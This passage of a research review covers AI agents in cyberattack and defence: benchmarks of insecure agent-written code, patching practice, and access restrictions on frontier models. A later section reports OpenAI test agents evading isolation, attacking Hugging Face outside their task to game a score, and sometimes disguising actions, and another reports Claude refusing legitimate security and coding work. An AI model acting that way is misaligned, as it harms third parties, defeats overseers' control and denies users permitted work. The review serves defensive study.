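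This is one expert's experience with one flaw, and Schneier's excerpt mentions no attempt without the hint. But CyberGym compared attempts with and without a hint on a large scale, and a short description nearly tripled GPT-4.1's success rate. A hint helps because it narrows the search, and the agent can then test its guesses.

If rumors are enough, the common open-source practice of discussing and writing code in public becomes risky, because a fix can be visible before users can install it. Shorter embargoes leave less time for leaks but also less time to write a good patch, and Anthropic's new deadlines will sharpen this trade-off. Small projects may suffer most. According to the reader's comment that cites M-Trends, Madhavapeddy remarked that their maintainers don't yet have access to the strongest models.

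### Unit 42's judgment

In late August, Unit 42, the threat intelligence team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, announced that AI had shifted the balance of power from defenders to attackers. In its main example, reported by Kapko (2026) in *Unit 42 warns AI has shifted balance of power*, an attacker used agents to exploit 50 applications and other weaknesses at a Palo Alto Networks customer in less than ten hours. Sam Rubin, a senior vice president at Unit 42, estimated that this would have taken at least ten days without AI.

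Palo Alto Networks sells security products, and customers have more reason to buy them if they think attackers are winning. The public evidence at the time was a single case with an estimated comparison. Unit 42 also relied on its own tests of advanced models that attackers couldn't yet use, so part of its judgment was a forecast.

The forecast has held up fairly well. Within three months, the NCSC and the FBI, neither of which sells products, were reporting the same kind of attack. The NCSC's Dave Chismon had separately argued that AI would help attackers more in the short term.

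A rise in attacks doesn't prove that defenses work less well. If attackers make five times as many attempts and the same share succeed, breaches rise fivefold. The figures also omit attacks that the summer's patches prevented. In October, Moody's noted that no criminal or state group was publicly known to have carried out an attack on the scale of the break-in by OpenAI's agents during testing.

Unit 42 is probably right that attackers have gained more than defenders since August. But the gain seems to come more from cheap automation than from better vulnerability detection. Unit 42 also reports that attackers get in mainly through stolen or misused logins.

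### What the figures miss

Counts of exploited flaws are too low, partly because many victims never learn how attackers got in, or even that they did. On December 4, CISA's widely used list of exploited flaws contained none of the eight OpenEMR flaws that VulnCheck had seen attackers use.

The missing cases are probably not typical. The NCSC describes current attack agents as noisy and easy to detect, though it warns that later ones may be quieter. An attacker who knows of a valuable undisclosed flaw has good reason to be careful, since getting caught could lead to a patch. In RAND's study, such flaws stayed secret for years on average. Finding no new flaws in three months of attacks is therefore only weak evidence that attackers have none.

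It is also hard to tell whether an attacker used AI. Investigators look for traces of known tools and for behavior such as very fast decisions and immediate use of newly stolen passwords, but an ordinary script can be fast too. A person who uses a model privately to write an exploit may leave no sign of it. Investigators can therefore miss AI use or report it where there was none, and the autumn's publicity may have made victims quicker to suspect AI.

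The rise in attacks has lasted only about three months, and the models are still improving. Moody's cites an estimate by the AI Security Institute that open models are four to seven months behind the best ones in cyber capability. If that is right, open models reached Mythos Preview's April level between August and November, just as attacks were rising. The timing could be a coincidence, and the NCSC's account suggests that attackers benefited more from cheap access than from new abilities. The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), published in early December, warns that continued progress changes the risk for every organization. On the same estimate, open models would match today's strongest ones between April and July 2027, so attackers may not rely on familiar weaknesses for much longer.

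## What the evidence means for deploying coding agents

Coding agents produce working code far more often than secure code, and a model often writes a flaw that it can identify in a later review. Organizations that use agents to write software therefore need a separate security check. Agents can also do much of the reviewing and repairing, but repairs happen faster when the people running the agent control the software. Limiting who can use the strongest models gives defenders extra time, probably months rather than years.

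### How often agents write insecure code

Code can pass every functional test and still contain a vulnerability, so recent benchmarks test correctness and security separately. An early one, *BaxBench* (2025), tested 11 leading models on 392 tasks that involved building the server side of web applications. Even the best models rarely produced code that was both correct and secure.

*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 186 features from existing Python projects. Vibe coding means telling an agent what the software should do and accepting the result with little or no reading of the code. Human programmers had first written each feature with a vulnerability and later repaired it. The researchers removed the feature and had an agent write it again from a description that didn't mention the risk. The agent that completed the most tasks, SWE-agent with Claude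 4 Sonnet, produced working code in 57.0% of them, but code that also passed the security tests in only 11.8%. In one task, it wrote a password check that let users log in normally, but an attacker could have used differences in its response time to learn which usernames exist.

Newer models write more working code, but most of it still fails the security tests. *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*, a leaderboard run by the security company Endor Labs, extends these tasks to 2026 models. GPT-5.5 scored 84.9% for function and 24.0% for security in the coding tool Cursor, and 62.6% and 22.4% in OpenAI's Codex. The choice of tool greatly affected how much code worked but hardly affected how much was secure.

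*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test so far. It uses 150 real vulnerabilities in seven languages and asks the agent to write a function, a file or a larger part of the project. Hidden tests check whether the code works, then replay an attack on the running program. Six leading models wrote working code in 73.6% to 91.3% of the 450 tasks. Claude Fable 5 did best on security, writing code that was both working and secure in 25.1% of tasks.

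Failure rates are much lower on shorter tasks. *SecReason* (2026) found that 13.2% to 35.6% of working code failed the security tests, depending on the model. *SPLASH* (2026) reports an insecure share of 6% for Claude Opus 5 and 8% for GPT-5.6 Sol on 80 tasks. For coding agents, however, it reports that about a third of working solutions were insecure.

| Test | Model or agent | Working code that was insecure |
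|---|---|---|
| *SecReason* | Six models | 13–36% |
| *SPLASH* | Coding agents | 31–34% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Claude 4 Sonnet in SWE-agent | 79% |
| Endor Labs | GPT-5.5 in Cursor | 72% |
| Wu and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 72% |

The choice of tasks probably explains most of this spread. Zhao and colleagues used only features that programmers had already implemented insecurely, and Wu and colleagues also started from known flaws, favoring large projects and complicated repairs. The high rates are strong evidence that an organization can't infer security from passing functional tests. They don't show that agents write less secure code than people do, because the original human versions of these features would all have failed the security tests. Given how the tasks were chosen, the rates also aren't an estimate of how much everyday code from agents is vulnerable.

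How often models write secure code depends heavily on the type of flaw they have to avoid. In the tests by Wu and colleagues, the models wrote working, secure code in 34.3% of attempts on memory-safety tasks, but in only 2.4% of attempts when a server had to refuse to contact certain addresses and 0.7% when the program had to withhold some data. Copying data correctly, as in `greet`, includes checking its length. But who may see a customer record depends on what the owner wants, so an agent could understand everything the program does and still not know that rule.

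Organizations should therefore write such rules into the task. All six models did worst on these two kinds of flaw, though only 15 of the 150 scenarios involved them. Wu and colleagues didn't test whether a written rule solves the problem, so this advice is a reasonable inference from the pattern of failures.

### Whether a model that can spot a flaw avoids writing it

In *TOSSS*, Damie, Ertan and colleagues (2026) measured how well 14 models tell secure code from vulnerable code. They showed each model two versions of the same function, from before and after a security patch, and asked which one it preferred. Each model judged 500 pairs in C or C++ and 500 in Java. Random choice would score 0.5.

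The scores ranged from 0.48 for Mistral Large to 0.89 for Kimi K2.5, which reached that score on C and C++ when the prompt asked for the more secure version. Without that request, the best score was 0.878, from GLM-5, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run. Two models built for coding were among the bottom four. Asking for security raised the average score by only two to three points.

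These scores are much higher than those reported by Cichoń and Dmitruk, whose best recent model classified both functions correctly in about a quarter of pairs, but choosing between two versions is easier. The model can compare them to find what the patch changed, and a tendency to answer "vulnerable" doesn't lower its score. A model could also do well on TOSSS without understanding what the code does. Patched functions were longer in 87.5% of Cichoń and Dmitruk's pairs. If the same is true in TOSSS, always picking the longer function would match the best models. Damie and colleagues don't report how this rule would score.

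TOSSS argues that a model that can't recognize the secure version of a piece of code is unlikely to write it. That is plausible, but recognizing it isn't enough. GLM-5.3, a later version of the model that scored highest on TOSSS, produced working, secure code in only 21.3% of the tasks set by Wu and colleagues.

*Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence. The researchers took 20 places in real C and C++ projects where a memory flaw had once existed, removed the code and had agents write it again. They made two versions of each project, one where similar code elsewhere in the project was mostly secure and one where it was mostly insecure, and kept the task the same. They then used an input known to trigger the old flaw to check whether the agent had reintroduced it.

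GPT-5.6 Sol wrote secure code in 91.0% of attempts when similar code was secure and in 42.0% when it wasn't. Across five models, the average difference was 35.4 percentage points, and the smallest was 25.0. In a second experiment, agents wrote a new web application next to other applications that it didn't depend on. Compared with having no neighbors, insecure neighbors lowered the share of results that were both correct and secure by 3.4 points on average, and secure neighbors raised it by 4.4. Neighbors with flaws that couldn't occur in the new application had little consistent effect, so the agents seem to copy particular mistakes rather than become careless around bad code.

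The researchers then asked three of the agents whether the vulnerable code they had just written contained any bugs. On average, the agents identified the exact flaw in 69.9% of cases. Without being asked, Claude Opus 5.5 had warned about the flaw in 11.8% of its vulnerable results and Claude Opus 5 in 5.9%, while the other three models never did.

*Broken by Default* (2026) reports a similar result for programs that a constraint solver had proved vulnerable. On review, the models that wrote them recognized 70 of 89 as vulnerable. But every program in that review was vulnerable, so a model that labels all code vulnerable would have scored 100%. Sun and colleagues used a stricter test, which required the agent to name the right flaw, but they don't report how often the same question leads agents to report flaws in code that has none.

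A model that can spot a flaw often writes it anyway. When asked to explain their choices, the agents said in 76.5% of cases that they had followed similar code elsewhere in the project. Such explanations aren't reliable on their own, but the experiment supports them because changing only the similar code changed the results.

*SoK: AI Secure Code Generation* (Patir, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found the same gap between knowledge and practice. It tested models with 6,382 questions about the rules of secure coding. Models that knew the rules better also wrote more secure code, though this could partly reflect general ability. But many models failed to apply rules they could explain, so better understanding of programs may improve an agent's code reviews more than the code it writes.

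### Reminders, reviews and older code

Adding a sentence about security to the prompt is the easiest precaution. When Wu and colleagues did this, the share of code that was both working and secure rose from 24.7% to 46.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, by about 16 points for Qwen3.8-Max and 17 for GLM-5.3, but by only one point for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The share of code that worked, whether or not it was secure, hardly changed for the first three models. The researchers repeated all 450 tasks with the same models, so this is strong evidence that a reminder is worth adding. Even with the reminder, 47% of GPT-5.6 Sol's working code was insecure.

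Zhao and colleagues found smaller gains from more detailed help. Their prompts already included a general reminder. Telling Claude 4 Sonnet exactly which type of weakness to avoid raised its success rate from 11.8% to 15.1%, about six more tasks out of 186. When the agent had to list the likely weaknesses itself before starting, the share of working code fell from 57.0% to 50.0%. Newer models may use such hints better, but this drop is a reason to rerun functional tests after changing a prompt.

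A reminder also doesn't stop agents from copying old mistakes. With a general reminder, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote secure code in every attempt when the similar code was secure, but in only 68.0% of attempts when that code was insecure. Telling agents to follow the project's existing style, a common and otherwise sensible instruction, increased the difference for all five models.

Developers should repair known flaws before asking an agent to extend the code around them, as Sun and colleagues recommend. The evidence that insecure code leads agents to write more insecure code is strong, because the experiment varied only whether the existing code was secure. But the experiment covered single tasks at 20 places in five projects, and nobody has yet followed a project through years of agent contributions to see whether flaws accumulate.

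The experiments also provide some support, but only moderate evidence, for a separate review after the agent finishes writing code. They show that agents can identify many flaws in their own code, but not whether agents would repair those flaws correctly or how many false alarms the reviews would raise.

Using a different model as the reviewer might help further. Wu and colleagues tested six models and found that 44.0% of the tasks were solved securely by at least one of them, compared with 25.1% by the best model alone. Choosing among the models' solutions would reach 44.0% only if the secure one were picked every time. The result also doesn't show that one model would notice another's mistakes.

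Ordinary static analyzers are a poor substitute for this review. According to *SPLASH*, they flagged 15% of the insecure programs and 12% of the secure ones, so a warning was only weak evidence that a program was vulnerable.

### Repairing existing software

Agents can also review and repair code already in use, but the results depend heavily on who controls that code. Companies using Anthropic's Claude Security, which finds flaws and proposes repairs, patched over 2,100 flaws in their own code in three weeks. By then, open-source maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them.

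Owners probably repair flaws faster, but these numbers don't show by how much. Anthropic doesn't say how many flaws Claude Security reported, so the 2,100 repaired flaws could be most of them or a small part. It also doesn't break them down by severity or show how many of the repairs were correct. Mozilla's record also suggests that owners repair flaws faster, since it fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April 2026, when it was searching its own code with AI.

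Even large companies depend on software they don't control. *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (Poireault, 2026) quotes a security executive at Chainguard, a supplier of secured open-source software, who said banks had used frontier models to find flaws they were "not equipped to fix". At least five industry groups formed between May and July to speed up repairs to open-source software, and the US government started a program called Gold Eagle to coordinate reports and patches. It is too early to judge their results.

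An organization with a limited budget should therefore begin with its own code. Before reporting a flaw in other people's software, it should check that the flaw is real and that no one has already reported it, since each report adds to the maintainers' work. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, complained in May that researchers using the same AI tools were reporting the same flaws.

OpenSSF (2026), the Open Source Security Foundation, published a guide in October on finding and fixing vulnerabilities with AI. It is meant to outlast particular tools, so it concentrates on how to organize the work. Much of its advice matches published findings, although the strength of the support varies:

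| Advice | Relevant finding | Strength of the support |
|---|---|---|
| Find possible flaws in one step and confirm them in another | In 27% of the violations that models missed in short C programs, the model had seen the bug and dismissed it | Moderate, because nobody compared one step with two |
| Run the AI several times | Four agent programs using GPT-4.1 together solved nearly twice as many CyberGym tasks as the best one | Strong |
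| Require tests and human review for every AI patch | Codex's patches stopped the known crash in 97% of PatchBench tasks but met every condition in 59% | Strong, though the benchmark selects difficult repairs |
| Turn each repaired flaw into a permanent test | Developers' new tests rejected 42% of patches that had passed the existing ones | Strong, though some of those tests were too strict |
| Start now, without waiting for the best models | Claude Security's customers used Opus 4.7, a weaker model than Mythos Preview | Moderate, because the number of wrong reports is unknown |

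The guide warns that AI often repairs the symptom and leaves the cause. *SecProbe* (2026) supports this with 353 repair tasks scored out of 100. The vulnerable projects averaged 44.5 before repair and between 51 and 76 afterwards, depending on the agent. So an agent's patch can be a useful draft for a maintainer, even if nobody should install it unchanged.

OpenSSF also advises developers to limit vibe coding, evaluate every proposed change before merging it, and run agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts what they can access. A person should approve risky actions and be able to stop the agent at any time.

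### Harm from the agent's own actions

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym showed why the sandbox is needed when they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nobody had told them to attack it. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, gives an outside account in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Its investigators worked at OpenAI for six days with a researcher from Redwood Research.

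OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had been assigned to exploit flaws that couldn't be exploited, so they looked for other ways to get a passing score. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Agents joined in even though they recognized that the attack was outside their assigned task. In about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, agents disguised some of their actions, all on a small scale.

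METR's account has limits. The investigators left much of the analysis to AI agents they describe as often unreliable, the data omitted a small part of the activity, and OpenAI could remove confidential details. But the investigators had more than a thousand transcripts, including the agents' reasoning, so the main facts are well supported.

The incident is strong evidence that agents can cause serious harm while pursuing an ordinary goal such as a better score. It is weak evidence of how often this would happen in normal software work, because these agents were taking a hacking test and some used an unusually persistent internal model. But agents do sometimes look beyond the project on ordinary coding tasks. In the experiments by Sun and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to retrieve the project's original source code in half of its attempts, failing each time because the researchers had turned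 off network access. Searching for public code is not an attack, but unrestricted network access would make both possible.

Organizations should give agents network access only when the task needs it, and prevent agents working in parallel from communicating through shared services. They should also keep the record of an agent's actions where the agent can't alter it. The July incident directly supports these measures. Letting agents report impossible tasks without penalty might also help, but METR's account includes no test of this.

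### Who should get the strongest models

Anthropic released Mythos Preview in stages through Project Glasswing so that its partners could repair important software before attackers had a similar model. In May, Anthropic said that no company had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such models, and that it would make them generally available once it had developed better safeguards.

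Since then, Anthropic has relied more on checking who its users are. Anthropic says everybody can still use its public models to review code, repair known problems and look for flaws in their own source code. Automatic safeguards may interrupt other security work, such as analyzing malware or confirming that an exploit works. Professionals who need to do this work can apply to the Cyber Verification Program, which now includes Mythos 5.1 and has three levels of access. According to Anthropic, business and developer accounts can apply for any level, while the cheaper individual and team plans are eligible only for Defense Access. The program is free, but customers must let Anthropic retain their data. Some requests remain blocked even for verified users. Cycode, a security company in the program, gives writing ransomware and stealing data in bulk as examples.

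OpenAI has two counterparts, Trusted Access for Cyber and Daybreak, which Poireault reports followed Project Glasswing.

The case for restriction is that a very capable model would make attacks easy for almost anyone, while defenders need time to install fixes. ExploitGym supports the claim about attacks, because in May only the two strongest models exploited more than a few flaws with standard defenses on. The stakes have risen since then, because GPT-6.2 Astra, with its safeguards disabled, took over the AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network in every attempt.

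Critics object that these schemes favor large companies over small ones, independent researchers and volunteers. The schemes can also block legitimate work. PiunikaWeb (2026) reports that Claude repeatedly refused to continue a security researcher's work on exploits, and that earlier messages in a conversation could cause it to reject even a simple follow-up. A few complaints don't show how common such refusals are. Wu and colleagues found that Anthropic's safety checks blocked some of Claude Fable 5's attempts at tasks that asked only for ordinary features, so blocking can also affect developers who aren't doing security work.

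Open-weight models complicate both positions, because no company can withdraw them or verify everyone who runs them. The AI Security Institute estimates that they trail the best models by four to seven months. If that is right, restricting the best models delays attackers by about that long. The delay may be shorter, since attackers also use illegally resold access to commercial models.

A delay of a few months can still be valuable, as Mozilla's 271 repairs to Firefox 150 show. But many defenders can't use it fully. Seven months after Project Glasswing began, maintainers had fixed only about one in eight of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them.

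A small team can do much of its everyday checking with an open model, but it may struggle to use one to prove that a difficult flaw is dangerous. GLM-5 led TOSSS when the prompt didn't mention security. When reminded about security, GLM-5.3 wrote working, secure code in 38.2% of tasks, compared with 46.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The gap was much larger in exploitation, where Mythos Preview exploited nearly 40 times as many of ExploitGym's intended flaws as GLM-5.1 did.

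The banks' experience suggests that access alone would not remove the disadvantage either. A small company that writes its own software would probably gain most from a stronger model, because it can install the fixes itself. A volunteer project that already has more reports than it can handle would gain more from paid help with patches.

Temporary restrictions on the most capable models are therefore reasonable if the companies give small software makers and maintainers early access and help pay for repairs. This recommendation rests on weaker evidence than the advice about reminders or patch tests, because no study has compared attacks under restricted and open release. The right length for a restriction depends on how long defenders take, once they have access, to develop and test working protection, which nobody has measured.
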